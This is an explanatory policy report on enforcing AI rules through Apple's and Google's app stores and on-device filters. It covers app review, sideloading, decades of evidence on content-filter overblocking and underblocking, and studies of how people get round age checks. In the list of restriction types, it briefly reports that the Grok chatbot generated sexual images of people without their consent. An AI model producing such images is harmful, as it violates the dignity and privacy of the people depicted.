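# App stores and device-level filtering as places to enforce AI rules

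## What are app stores and device filters, and why use them to govern AI?

An app store is an online shop where people get software for their phones. Apple runs the App Store for iPhones, and Google runs Google Play for phones that use its Android operating system. The US Department of Commerce's *Competition in the Mobile Application Ecosystem* (2023) reported that more than 99% of mobile devices run Apple's or Google's operating system, and that more than 90% of Android downloads come from Google Play. A device filter is software on the phone itself that checks images, messages or pages and blocks some of them. Governments and campaigners now ask Apple and Google to use both tools to enforce limits on AI.

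The appeal comes from the position the two companies hold. An app store is a chokepoint, a point that most traffic or distribution must pass through, so control there reaches many users at once. A company that controls a chokepoint and can refuse access is a gatekeeper.

### How an app reaches a phone

A developer, who may be one person or a large company, opens an account with the store and accepts its contract. The developer then submits the finished program file (the binary) with a description, screenshots and answers to a questionnaire that sets the age rating. If the app has user accounts, Apple's *App Review Guidelines* also require the developer to give the reviewer a working login.

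App review is the set of checks a store runs on an app before listing it and again when the developer updates it. Apple combines automated scanning with human reviewers and answers 90% of submissions in under 24 hours, according to its *App Review* page. Apple received 9.1 million submissions in 2025, or about 25,000 a day, and rejected 2.09 million of them, according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. Most rejections had little to do with harm, with 1.35 million recorded under Apple's performance rules, which cover crashes, broken links and unfinished features, and 151,000 under its safety rules. Google relies more on automation. It runs over 10,000 checks on each app it publishes, keeps rechecking apps afterwards, and stopped 1.75 million apps from reaching Google Play in 2025.

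An approved app gets a page in the store. Apple divides its store into 175 national storefronts, so it can remove an app in one country and keep it everywhere else. It also reviews updates, most of which then install automatically. Apple devices make about 47 billion automatic updates a week, compared with 0.7 billion that users start by hand.

Apple removed 166,899 apps from its store in 2025. It removed about 91,000 for fraud, another 72,000 in a clean-up of outdated apps, and 360 for breaking its rule against sexual and pornographic content.

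The stores also take a share of what users pay. Apple generally requires apps that sell digital features to offer its own payment system, with exceptions that differ by country. In the European Union, Apple (2026) set its commission at 26% from October 1, and at 15% for the vast majority of developers. Google charged 30% until March, according to Engadget's *Google ends its 30 percent app store fee* (2026). Under Google's *A new era for choice and openness*, the rate falls to 20% on purchases in newly installed apps and 10% on subscriptions, plus a separate fee for developers who use Google's billing. The new rates will apply worldwide by September 2027. Stores therefore earn money from the same apps their reviewers are supposed to reject, which may make them review those apps less strictly.

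### Apple's gate and Google's

Apple makes the phone, the operating system and the store, and in most of the world the App Store is the only approved way for an ordinary user to add an app. In the EU and Japan, developers can also use rival stores, and in the EU they can offer apps from their own websites. Apple still puts those apps through Notarization, a lighter check for basic functionality and serious threats. Its rules on hidden features and chatbots apply in both checks, but its rule against overtly sexual material applies only in the App Store. An AI app that the App Store would reject for overtly sexual material can therefore still reach an iPhone in Paris through a rival store or the developer's website.

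Google licenses Android to many manufacturers and has always allowed sideloading (installing apps from outside the official store), but it has not made this easy. A lawsuit by 37 state attorneys general, cited in the Department of Commerce's report, alleged that Google's own staff counted more than 15 steps to sideload an app, compared with two to install it from Google Play.

Google will require developers who distribute outside Google Play to verify their identity. According to the timeline in Google's *Android developer verification*, this starts on September 30, 2026 with participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. The rules go global in January 2027, as Simons reported in *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (2026), though users can still install unverified apps after extra steps and a 24-hour wait. Google also scans apps already on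 the phone, whatever their source, but it aims those scans at malware and fraud. Google can therefore verify a developer and find no malware in an app without learning what pictures the app makes.

### Why an AI app is hard to inspect

Most AI apps rely on a model that runs on a server. The user types a question or picks a photo, the app sends it over the internet, the model computes a reply, and the app displays it. The software installed on the phone contains the buttons, the login and the server's address. The model determines what the app will and will not produce, and it may belong to another company that rents out access.

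Apple tells developers to keep the server running during review, so a reviewer can try the service as it works that day. After approval, the developer can swap the model, rewrite the standing instructions sent with each request, or loosen the checks on the model's replies. These changes don't alter any files on the phone, so the store has no update to review.

Apple forbids apps to hide features or download code that changes what they do, and it holds developers responsible for chatbots "not embedded in the binary". Sifaoui's *Apple updates App Store rules on data use, age-gating, external software* (2025) reports that Apple tightened its rules on outside software in November 2025. Apple also requires apps to get the user's permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI. These rules make developers answerable, but they don't let Apple monitor the server. Apple does catch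 some apps that change after approval, and its report *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) counts nearly 59,000 such removals in 2025. Those apps had turned to financial fraud, which leaves behind angry customers and payment records that a chatbot may not leave when it becomes more permissive.

Google openly relies on developers and users to help enforce its rules for AI apps. It makes developers responsible for whatever their apps generate, and its policy on AI-generated content requires a way for users to report offensive output from inside the app.

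Developers can also offer the same model through a web page, which users open in a browser without installing an app. The app store then neither reviews the product nor collects a commission. Microsoft told the Department of Commerce that Apple's restrictions on browsers make web apps less capable than installed ones. Those limits are a handicap for games but matter less for chatbots, which need little more than a text box.

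A model stored on the device works without a connection, and its developer cannot change it without sending new files. If those files come inside the app, the app store's reviewer can at least test the whole product. But the files often don't have to come with the app. An open-weight model is an AI model whose files anyone can download and run on their own hardware, and an app that only runs such files may look harmless and empty when the store reviews it. Once the files are on the device, no one can stop the model by shutting down a server.

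### Filters and age signals

Filtering is older than app stores. A network filter is software that a school, library or internet provider runs to block web pages. A school might use one to block betting sites on any laptop using its Wi-Fi. The filter only works on that network, so a pupil can avoid it by switching to mobile data.

An on-device filter is software on a phone or computer that inspects and blocks content, and it goes wherever the device goes. One example is Apple's Communication Safety, which warns children about sensitive images in their messages. Fox 5 NY's *iOS 26 will let parents manage who their kids text* describes how Apple extended the feature in 2025 to blur nudity in shared photo albums and intervene during video calls.

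Every filter makes two kinds of mistake. Overblocking means blocking material the rule was not meant to cover, as when a pornography filter blocks a page about breast cancer. Underblocking means letting through material the rule was meant to stop, as when the same filter misses a pornographic site that opened last week. Making a given filter stricter usually reduces underblocking but increases overblocking.

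Rules about children also require knowing the user's age. Age assurance is any method of establishing that age, from self-declaration to identity documents or a face scan. An age signal is a message from the store or operating system telling an app which age bracket its user falls in. TechNave's *Apple enhances Child Safety with New Parental Tools* described Apple's version, in which a parent can let an app learn that a child is "13+" without sharing a birth date. If the age on the account is wrong, every app that relies on the signal receives the same error.

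### Four kinds of restriction

Proposals to govern AI through these gatekeepers fall into four kinds, and each requires Apple or Google to know something different.

- Banning a type of tool. The main target is the nudify app, which uses AI to make a fake nude or sexual image of a real person. The store has to know what an app does, and that is hardest with a dual-use app, one with ordinary uses whose functions also allow abuse, such as a face-swap tool. General chatbots can raise the same problem. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The Drive For Age Assurance Is Turning App Stores Into Childhood Regulators*, reported calls to remove Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, from both stores after it generated sexual images of people without their consent.
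- Keeping minors off a service, such as a companion chatbot. Here the store has to know the user's age, and several age-check laws would make it find out.
- Excluding a particular company's AI. The store has to know only who the publisher is, so this is the easiest of the four to carry out. There is a precedent outside AI: a US law aimed at apps under foreign control made Apple withhold 39 apps by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, from its US storefront until February 13, 2025.
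- Blocking a type of output, whichever app or website it comes from. The phone has to recognise the content itself, as a UK plan on nude images would have it do. App review is no help with this; it takes an on-device filter.

### The case for and the case against

Supporters' first argument is that regulating app stores means dealing with far fewer companies. A regulator that wants thousands of AI developers to change their conduct has to find them first, and many are small or abroad. Apple and Google are two large firms that are easy to find and have lawyers and a lot to lose. Casey Stefanski, who directs the campaign group Digital Childhood Alliance, told Stokel-Walker that app stores are "the digital gatekeepers of our children's lives" and have so far had no accountability.

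Supporters add that app stores already enforce rules on developers. The stores decide which apps to list, how those apps take payment and what content they may carry, so they could add an AI rule or an age check to their existing requirements. Stores can also delist an app at once and close the developer's account, which puts the developer's other apps at risk, whereas a court case against a developer takes months or years.

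Using app stores also saves work, because the store can do once what each app would otherwise have to do itself. The App Store Accountability Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would have parents give a child's age when they set up the device and leave the store to block unsuitable apps. Michael Veale, a professor of technology law at University College London, is sceptical of the stores as regulators, but accepts that age checks in every app would produce a hodge-podge and could "massively hinder innovation" unless they became much cheaper.

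The weakest part of the case for governing AI through app stores is the claim that their existing review process would be enough. Veale cited 2016 figures giving Apple's reviewers about 13 minutes per app. Apple has since added more AI to the process, but the volume of apps is still a constraint. Staff who checked apps for Samsung's store averaged six minutes per app and, according to Veale, usually did not open it. He also noted that reviewers' pay depends on getting apps into the store. Stores might do better with more time and different incentives, but a law cannot rely on the existing process to inspect apps for safety.

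Another objection is that users whom the store turns away can try the website, sideload the app or use a laptop. Governments are making some of these routes easier. To promote competition, the Department of Commerce recommended fewer restrictions on sideloading and rival stores, and Apple opened the iPhone to other distributors in the EU under pressure from regulators. One part of government wants app stores to control access more tightly while another is making the stores easier to bypass, and both have respectable reasons.

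Critics also distrust the motives behind the shift. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children and media at the London School of Economics, sees "a kind of passing of the buck" by social media platforms that would like device makers to take on the legal liability and be the ones who annoy users.

The most serious worry is that a faster, more precise way to remove AI apps in a democracy would also be available to every other government with jurisdiction over the store. Apple's stated policy is to follow the law of each country where it operates. In 2025 it removed 2,045 apps at the demand of governments, 1,213 of them in Russia.

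Whether a gatekeeper suits a particular AI rule comes down to three tests:

- Can the gatekeeper see the conduct? Apple can read a publisher's name off an account, but it cannot see what a remote model generated for someone last night.
- Can users go round it? A detour that exists on paper matters less than one that many people take, so the test is how common evasion is, and whether the people the rule most needs to stop are the ones who manage it.
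- What else does it block? The answer covers ordinary overblocking, such as a lost photo editor or a medical image behind a blur, and also whatever a less scrupulous government would do with the same control.

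## How accurate have content filters been?

Much of the best evidence on web filters comes from American lawsuits. In 2000 the US Congress passed the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), which tied some federal funding for schools and libraries to the use of pornography filters. Opponents sued, and both sides hired experts to test the software. Those tests, and later ones in Australia and Europe, are the closest thing to a track record for proposals to have gatekeepers filter AI. Their error rates range from under 1% to over 80%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the testers counted.

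### How a filter decides

Most web filters use a list of addresses that a filtering company has sorted into categories such as pornography or gambling. The school or library chooses which categories to block. Resnick, a University of Michigan professor hired as an expert witness by a library district in Washington state, traced what happens when a patron requests a page. A small device in the branch checks its memory for a recent rating of that address and, if it has none, gets one from the filtering company. The device then fetches the page or blocks it.

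A coarser kind of list filter works on the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns a name like yahoo.com into the numeric address of a server. AV-Comparatives' *DNS Test 2025* (2025) describes DNS filtering as a practical alternative to installing software on each device, since it stops a site before it loads. But a DNS lookup contains only the site's name, so the filter has to block the whole site or none of it.

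Keyword filters block pages based on the words they contain. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, which heard the challenge to CIPA's library rules in 2002, compared two of them. One blocks every page containing the word "sex", so it misses little but blocks a great deal of innocent material. The other blocks only pages containing the phrase "free pictures of people having sex", so it rarely blocks innocent material but misses much of what it is meant to catch.

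Newer filters analyze the content itself. An image classifier trained on labelled pictures estimates how likely a new picture is to show, say, nudity. A language model can process a whole passage and compare it with a written rule, so it has a better chance of telling a safe-sex leaflet from pornography. Somebody still has to choose how high the estimated likelihood of a violation must be before the software blocks something, which involves the same trade-off as keyword filtering.

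Address lists contain errors mostly because the web is too big for people to review. In 2002 the filtering companies had between eight and a few dozen reviewers each, while the web grew by about 1.5 million pages a day. So they usually rated a whole site at once and rarely rechecked old ratings. One product blocked all of Salon, a news and culture magazine, because it ran a regular column about sex. The companies also blocked translation sites and archives of old pages, since a patron could read almost anything through those.

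Some companies also blocked numeric addresses, which many unrelated sites can share. Blocking them still affects unrelated sites. OONI, which tracks internet censorship, found in *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* that blocking 4 to 20 numeric addresses within an hour affected more than 400,000 domains. Amnesty International's Irish site was among those blocked during matches.

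### Two ways to count the same mistake

A 5% overblocking rate can mean that a filter blocks 5% of innocent pages or that 5% of the pages it blocks are innocent, and the two rates can differ greatly for the same filter. Underblocking rates are ambiguous in the same way. The Pennsylvania court gave the example of a library log of 1,010 websites, 10 of them pornographic, and a filter that misses 2 of the 10 and blocks nothing innocent. The filter has missed 20% of the pornographic sites, but dividing the 2 missed sites by the 1,002 sites it let through gives an underblocking rate of 0.2%. The government's expert had used the second method, and the court refused to rely on his underblocking figures.

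A filter's measured accuracy depends as much on the sample of sites tested as on the formula. Resnick criticised a rival expert, Bennett Haselton, for testing a random sample of all existing domains, which included neither google.com nor yahoo.com. Library patrons mostly visit popular sites, and Resnick expected filtering companies to rate those more carefully. His own test of the library's filter supported this expectation. The library was paying him $400 an hour, but his criticism is sound.

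He also objected that Haselton had classified every site alone. Resnick's team used stricter methods, and its raters still did not agree perfectly, so part of any measured error rate comes from disagreement over the right classification. *Calculating Error Rates For Filtering Software* describes the team's testing method for other researchers. The team accepted that some errors are unavoidable and suggested reducing the harm they cause, with measures such as easy appeals and quick overrides.

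### What stricter settings cost

The Kaiser Family Foundation, a US health research charity, ran the clearest test of how strictness affects accuracy. *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, by Richardson, Resnick and colleagues, appeared in the medical journal JAMA in December 2002. To imitate a teenager's searching, the researchers ran 24 searches on health topics and 6 for pornography. They sorted the 3,987 results by hand into 2,467 health pages, 516 pornographic pages and 1,004 that were neither. They then tested seven filtering products, six used in schools and libraries and one sold for home use, on these results and on 586 popular teenage health sites.

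| Setting | Pornography blocked | Health information blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 87% | 1.4% |
| Moderate | 90% | 5% |
| Most restrictive | 91% | 24% |

The first step up in strictness blocked 3 percentage points more pornography and 3.6 points more health information, a tradeoff some parents would accept. The second step blocked 1 point more pornography and 19 points more health information. The setting mattered more than the brand, since at the loosest level the best product blocked 0.6% of health pages and the worst blocked 2.3%.

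Average error rates make the filters look a little better than they are, because the mistakes cluster around certain topics. Even at the loosest setting, the products blocked about 10% of the health pages that came up for some searches, such as "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay". A teenager might notice the filter when looking up contraception but would hardly notice it when looking up diabetes. Government Technology reported that one company's product blocked a herpes fact sheet from the National Institutes of Health at its least restrictive level. At the strictest levels, some products also blocked the Food and Drug Administration's guide to birth control.

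*See No Evil* (2002), KFF's own summary, concluded that filters can block pornography without much harm to health searches as long as they aren't set to the maximum. But only one of the 20 school districts and library systems KFF surveyed used the least restrictive setting, according to InternetNews' *Study*.

### The experts in the library case

Cory Finnell, a consultant who was the government's expert in the CIPA case, drew his sample from the logs of three public libraries, so the patrons themselves had chosen the sites. His team visited the sites that each filter had blocked and judged whether they fitted the filter's own categories. The share that did not fit was 6.3% in Tacoma, Washington (53 of 836), 14.6% in Westerville, Ohio (27 of 185), and 5.4% in Greenville, South Carolina (87 of 1,607).

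The court treated these numbers as minimums. Patrons knew the filters were running and may have avoided borderline sites. Finnell had counted repeated blocked requests for one site as a single block, and he kept no copies of the pages, so nobody could check his team's judgments. When the plaintiffs showed him blocked sites with plainly harmless content, he could only suggest that the sites had changed since.

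David Biek, the head librarian at Tacoma's main library, had checked a random sample of 786 addresses blocked by the same filter and found that about 2% were wrongly blocked under the filter's own definitions. That is a third of Finnell's figure for the same library. Biek kept no raw data either, so it is hard to say which figure is more accurate.

Benjamin Edelman, a Harvard student working for the plaintiffs, tested four leading filters for mistakes using more than 500,000 web addresses. He chose the addresses from parts of the Yahoo directory unrelated to sex, such as "Government". Of these, 6,777 were blocked by at least one filter, including the sites of a Honduran orphanage, a site for aspiring dentists, a Buddhist nun's home page and a fan page for the Toronto Maple Leafs hockey team.

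Joseph Janes, who taught library science, then had 16 reviewers examine a random sample of 699 sites from the list. They judged 68% suitable for a public library and could not locate another 9%. Edelman had set out to find errors, so his list can't be used to estimate an overall error rate, but the court accepted that it contained at least a few thousand wrongly blocked sites. After Edelman put the list online, the company behind Cyber Patrol unblocked about 93% of the listed pages its product had been blocking. Months later, Websense was still blocking 76% of the listed pages it had blocked.

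The court struck down the library rules. According to the civil-liberties group ACLU, the Supreme Court upheld the law in 2003 on the understanding that a library must remove the filter if a patron asks. The filter's accuracy therefore depends partly on how libraries handle these requests, and they did not always handle them well. In the case where Resnick later testified, according to the *Plaintiffs' Counterstatement of Facts in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, the library received 92 requests to unblock sites in under five months and granted 12. The filter had classified a nonprofit ministry as "Gambling". Staff refused to unblock image-search sites for patrons who wanted pictures for an anatomy course or of the Normandy beaches on D-Day. This is the plaintiffs' account, but they attached the library's own records.

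### Why most blocks can be wrong when the target is rare

Suppose a filter examines 1,000,000 pages, of which 1% are pornographic. If it catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest, it blocks 9,500 pornographic pages and 49,500 others.

- Of the 10,000 pornographic pages, it blocks 9,500.
- Of the 990,000 other pages, it blocks 49,500.
- It therefore blocks 59,000 pages, and 84% of those blocks are mistakes.

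The filter is no worse at judging innocent pages than pornographic ones, but it has 99 times as many innocent pages to judge. Statisticians call the 1% share of pornographic pages the base rate, and when it is low, even a small overblocking rate blocks many innocent pages.

Real filters have faced almost exactly these conditions. The Child Online Protection Act of 1998 (COPA) would have required commercial pornography sites to check visitors' ages. To defend it, the US government had to show that less restrictive tools, filters above all, would not do the job as well. It commissioned a large study from a team that included Stark, in *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering*, a statistician's own notes on the work. The team drew random pages from the Google and MSN search indexes in 2005 and 2006, classified them by hand, and found that 1.1% were adult entertainment.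 It then tested 15 filter settings. Four of them, on the Google sample, show the range:

| Filter setting | Adult pages missed | Clean pages blocked | Share of all blocks that were mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Mature Teen | 8.9% | 22.6% | 96% |
| SafeEyes | 16.2% | 3.3% | 78% |
| CyberPatrol Custom | 31.0% | 1.4% | 65% |
| Norton Custom | 58.4% | 0.9% | 66% |

The last column is calculated from the other two and the 1.1% base rate. On this sample, all 15 settings made more wrong blocks than right ones. Norton blocked fewer than 1% of clean pages, but about two-thirds of its blocks were still wrong, and it missed more than half the pornography. The products also differed more than the Kaiser results suggest. SafeEyes had lower rates of both kinds of error than Verizon's filter, so a buyer could sometimes reduce overblocking without letting through more pornography.

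Mistakes were less common in Finnell's libraries, at only 5% to 15% of blocks, because people don't visit the web at random. When a fair number of users are trying to reach what a filter blocks, a smaller share of its blocks are mistakes. In the search indexes, Stark's strictest filter would block 22 or 23 clean pages for each adult page it blocked. The ratio was 7.6 to 1 among the results of actual searches, and about 1.1 to 1 for the most popular searches, where 14% of results were adult pages.

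The random sample still matters to publishers, because a clinic whose site is misclassified loses every reader behind that filter, even if people rarely complain. *Study of Average Error Rates for Censorware Programs*, by Peacefire, a group that campaigned against filters, used the same measure. One product blocked 51 of the first 1,000 .com domains that responded to the testers, and 42 of those blocks (82%) were errors. Another product had an error rate of 20%, but it blocked only five sites.

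The government's study ended up helping its opponents. The ACLU, which had brought the challenge, quoted Judge Lowell Reed's 2007 ruling that all but the worst filters were "far more effective than COPA would be". One reason is that about half of the adult pages in the two indexes came from outside the United States, where an American law on publishers is hard to enforce but a filter works just as well.

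### National trials in Australia, Europe and Britain

Australia's government wanted internet providers to filter content for the whole country, and its communications regulator, ACMA, tested filters in a laboratory in 2008. Electronic Frontiers Australia, which opposed the plan, reported in *EFA says filtering trial a failure* that the six filters missed between 2% and 13% of the content they should have blocked, and that all but one slowed connections by 21% to 86%. The most accurate filters were often the slowest. The news site Crikey noted that the six were from 26 products that companies had submitted, and that the lowest overblocking rate, the share of legitimate sites wrongly blocked, was still about 1%. That rate matters more for a national filter than for a school, because it applies to every legitimate site that people in the country might open.

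In 2009 the Australian government tested filters with nine internet providers and real customers, though one provider had only 15 customers in the trial (OpenNet Initiative, *Aussie 'Net filtering trial deemed a success despite problems*, 2009). The communications minister, Stephen Conroy, announced that the filters had blocked all of ACMA's blacklist, a fixed list of illegal web addresses. Crikey's *Internet filters can block ACMA's blacklist, so what* (2009) replied that this fell far short of protecting children. Blocking every address on a fixed list shows only that the software can match addresses to that list. Six of the providers also tried to block wider categories of content, and Computerworld's *Mandatory ISP level filtering report released* put their accuracy against an independent test list at 78% to 84%. The testers thought 100% accuracy was unlikely, partly because commercial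 lists vary so much.

The European Commission ran a series of tests of parental-control tools called SIP-Bench. *Filtering improved* (Collier, 2009) describes a three-year study in which 140 parents and teachers tried 26 tools for different age groups. iTnews' *Vista proven an effective net filter by EC tests* reports that all 26 products in the Commission's tests missed more than 20% of harmful content. Digital Trends' *EU to parents* describes a study of 26 tools for computers, three for game consoles and two for phones, which found them noticeably worse at filtering blogs and social networks than ordinary websites. This weakness is relevant to AI. Users write the content on a social network and it changes by the minute, so a rating for the whole site gives a parent very little information.

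In Britain, the large broadband providers agreed to offer "family friendly" filters and promote them to customers. The Open Rights Group, a digital-rights charity, built a tool called Blocked that checks whether providers block a given site. Its early results, reported by EFF, showed that 19% of 100,000 sites were blocked by at least one provider, with wide differences between providers. In 2019, Top10VPN's *ISP Website Blocks* reported that more than 760,000 of 35 million sites tested were blocked, or about 2%. Neither figure is an error rate, because both include sites that were blocked correctly.

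The British project did establish that wrong blocks hit important sites and last a long time. It identified over 400 charity, school and social support sites that providers had blocked, 120 of which were still blocked at publication. More than a quarter of the unblocking requests sent to providers in 2018 had gone unresolved. Providers cited the low number of complaints as a sign that the problem was trivial, but Open Rights Group's *Collateral Damage in the War Against Online Harms* argues that most website owners never suspect a block, so they have no reason to complain.

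### School filters today

American schools still filter the web under CIPA, and recent reporting suggests that filters still wrongly block health pages, as the products Kaiser tested did. The Markup's *Schools were just supposed to block porn* (2024) found schools blocking sex education, abortion information and resources for LGBTQ+ teenagers, including suicide-prevention sites. Some blocks also hindered basic research on Wikipedia. The reporters requested records from 26 districts in 14 states. The Markup's *How we investigated web censorship in schools* (2024) explains that they began with the 15 districts that had banned the most books, so the findings can't give a national rate.

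A survey of teachers by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights group, is broader but less direct, because it relies on what teachers had noticed. Nearly a third said their schools block LGBTQ+ content, and about half said schools block information on sexual orientation and reproductive health, according to The Markup's *Online censorship in schools is more pervasive than expected, new data shows* (2025). WIRED's *Inside America's School Internet Censorship Machine* described an 11th grader in Albuquerque who searched for the Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage and got a "Restricted" screen.

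Some overblocking results from districts' choices rather than software error. Districts choose which categories to block, and a filter that blocks a suicide-prevention site because it falls in one of those categories is working as configured. In Katy, Texas, for example, a better classifier would not have given students access to the Trevor Project, which works to prevent suicide among LGBTQ+ young people. The district let high-school students reach the site after civil-liberties groups filed a complaint, but Texas Standard reported that several Houston LGBTQ+ groups remained blocked. Klosek (2025), in *Recognizing and Resisting Censorship in Online Safety Bills*, traces the pattern to CIPA's wording and argues that vague terms like "harmful to minors" invite overblocking.

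Address lists work badly for AI chatbots. A district can block or allow a chatbot's whole website, but it can't allow help with algebra and refuse explicit role-play, because both come from the same address.

### Have newer classifiers changed the error rates?

The filters that families can buy don't show much improvement since 2002. *To Block Or Not To Block?*, a 2025 test, ran a large set of popular domains through three home routers, two DNS services and one software product. Some missed up to 96% of sensitive domains. The ASUS router let through over 95% of gambling sites, and a third of the domains that Netgear blocked on its "Adult" setting were accessible on its stricter "Child" setting. The products Kaiser tested in 2002 caught about nine in ten pornographic pages, though the comparison is loose because those products were for schools and Kaiser counted only pornography. Two decades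 of progress in machine learning most likely haven't reached the home products, which still decide what to block by domain.

Language models should filter text more accurately than keywords because they can use context, but the 2025 test doesn't show by how much. In the base-rate example, where 1% of pages are pornographic and the filter catches 95% of them, a language model would have to wrongly block fewer than about 1% of innocent pages for even half of its blocks to be right. For nine in ten to be right, it could wrongly block only about 0.1%. The lowest overblocking rate in Stark's index tests was 0.4%, from a filter that missed more than half of the pornography.

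### Why a conversation is harder to judge than a page

A company can rate a web page once and reuse the rating for every visitor, and an owner who disagrees can point to the page and appeal. A chatbot writes each reply for one person and may answer the same question differently the next day, so a filter can't rate its replies in advance. The filter has to judge each exchange as it happens, with no reviewer to check its decisions.

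The meaning of a message also depends on the messages before it. A line about not eating could come from a child with stomach flu or one with an eating disorder, and the filter may need the previous forty lines to tell which. Blocking every mention of self-harm cuts off teenagers who are asking for help, which is the same mistake as blocking the Trevor Project. But if the filter waits until it has enough context, the harmful reply may already be on the screen.

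Requests to make something are harder still to filter, because the filter has to act before the result exists and often without the fact that decides whether the request is acceptable. Changing the clothes in a photograph is routine work for a fashion shop but abuse when the person in it never agreed, and the picture can be identical in both cases. In 2002 the Pennsylvania court found that no conceivable technology could decide whether an image met the legal definition of obscenity. Software recognises images far better now, but an image doesn't show whether the person in it consented.

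Harmful exchanges may also be much rarer than pornographic pages. If 1 conversation in 10,000 broke a rule, the filter in the earlier example, which catches 95% of harmful content and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, would flag 95 harmful conversations and 49,995 innocent ones in every million.

A conversation filter would also be awkward to audit properly, because somebody would have to keep people's private conversations and have strangers read them, including the innocent ones that the filter flagged by mistake. Web pages are easy to save, but Finnell had not saved the ones in his study, and it lost much of its value as a result.

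## Do filters protect children, and how many users get round them?

A filter can sort pages correctly and still leave a child no better off, because the child may see the same picture on a friend's phone or might never have looked for it anyway. Error rates don't measure this, so some researchers compare children whose parents use a filter with children whose parents don't. Others measure how many people get past a block.

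### Homes with and without filters

In *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), the Oxford researchers Przybylski and Nash used two surveys to test whether home filters keep young people from seeing sexual images. The first, from 2010, had 13,176 usable pairs of parent and child from 25 countries, nearly all in the EU, with children aged 11 to 16. Parents told an interviewer whether they filtered websites, and the children filled in a confidential questionnaire about the past year.

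The second survey asked 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and their parents about the past six months. Przybylski and Nash preregistered it, publishing their analysis plan before collecting the data so that they could not choose a method to suit the results. The table shows the share of children who had seen sexual images online, with and without a filter at home.

| Survey | Any sexual images, no filter | Any sexual images, filter | Violent pornography, no filter | Violent pornography, filter |
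|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 countries, 2010 | 23% | 16% | 4% | 2% |
| Britain, 2018 | 39% | 39% | 7% | 14% |

To judge whether a gap matters in practice, the study adapted a measure from medicine, the number of patients a doctor must treat for one more to benefit. The adapted measure is the number of households that must filter to spare one child an encounter. The 7-point gap in 2010 works out at about 15 households over a year. For particular kinds of image, the number ranged from 17 (nudity) to 77 (violent pornography). The researchers had set 10 as the highest number they would call useful. The link between filtering and exposure was 0.07, on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link).

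The cut-off of 10 is debatable. A free filter that takes minutes to set up and protects one child in fifteen might be worth having if it did not also block some health pages.

Even the 2010 gap probably overstates the filters' effect. In that survey, 29% of parents of 11-year-olds used a filter, compared with 15% of parents of 16-year-olds, and the 16-year-olds were nearly five times as likely to have seen sexual images. Children in homes with filters therefore tended to be younger, and so less likely to have seen such images anyway. If the six age groups were the same size and filters did nothing, this age difference alone would produce a gap of about 3 percentage points.

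The British survey found no protective effect, and teenagers with filters reported more exposure to violent pornography than those without. This doesn't show that filters lead teenagers to it, because a parent may install a filter after finding violent pornography on a child's phone, and a survey taken at one moment can't show which came first. The 2010 survey didn't ask whether the filter covered the device the child used, and neither survey tested how well the filters worked. The questions were also broad enough to count a health page or a film with nudity, which a filter might rightly allow.

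Other studies' findings differ roughly by how old the studies are. Two that used data from 2005, before smartphones and tablets spread, found tentative signs that filters reduce the risk. Przybylski and Nash's earlier study, published in 2017, looked at upsetting online experiences in general among British adolescents. According to the review *Family and Educational Strategies for Cyberbullying Prevention*, they found convincing evidence that filters did not prevent these experiences, contrary to what they had expected. In both papers, they called for randomised trials, in which chance decides which families get a filter. This would keep children's ages and parents' worries from skewing the comparison.

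### Pornography sites that check ages

A home filter works only if the child can't switch it off. In August 2007 the Australian government began offering families free filtering software as part of an A$84 million scheme, and within days newspapers reported that a 16-year-old in Melbourne had got past it in about half an hour. That case shows that the filter could be bypassed, but not how many children would do it. Later studies have counted how many people get round restrictions, mostly by looking at what happens when websites themselves have to check ages.

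Louisiana began requiring pornography sites to verify visitors' ages in January 2023. By January 2026, 25 US states had such laws in force, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). Some large sites, including Pornhub, responded by blocking everyone in some of these states, including adults.

*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) used a preregistered design to measure how state age-verification laws affected Google searches. It compared each state that had a law with a weighted mix of states that didn't, chosen so that the mix's past searches matched the state's. The preprint, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, gives results for three months after the laws. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, and searches for the largest site that didn't comply rose by 48.1%. Searches are a rough guide,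 because a search isn't a visit and Google's data don't show the searcher's age.

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* measures behaviour more directly by following individuals' browsing. It found that the restrictions cut total time on adult sites by only about 10%. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top sites beforehand, about 50 were on sites that never restricted access. Another 30 continued through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a device appear to be somewhere else, and about 10 moved to sites that ignored the law. VPNs preserved roughly three-fifths of the time people had spent on the sites that did restrict access, but sites that didn't comply were a bigger gap in the laws.

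The UK made more progress by regulating the sites themselves. Its requirement for strong age checks took effect for the main pornography sites in July 2025. The ten most popular sites and most of the top 100 now have them, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026), a law firm's summary of a report by the communications regulator. PC Pro's *The VPN hunt is on* (2026) reports that visits to pornography sites fell by a third within three months, but that nobody can tell how many of the missing visitors were children.

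VPN use rose sharply in the same month, and many commentators assumed that teenagers were responsible. A view set out in a paper by the Phoenix Center, a US think tank, is that minors are especially adept with VPNs, so that age checks may get in the way of adults more than children. The surveys give this little support:

- Cawthorne (2025), in *New research from Childnet*, a summary of the British charity's survey, reports that 23% of young people said they had started using VPNs in the last three months, close to the 21% who had started a year earlier. Childnet concluded that the July surge did not come from children, although Childnet's *Young people's use of VPNs* (2025) does record some increase among 11- to 14-year-olds, in a small sample.
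- The regulator's own survey, as PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks* reported it, found that 25% of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a VPN in the past six months. Only 5% of children said they had bypassed an age check, and 16% thought they could.

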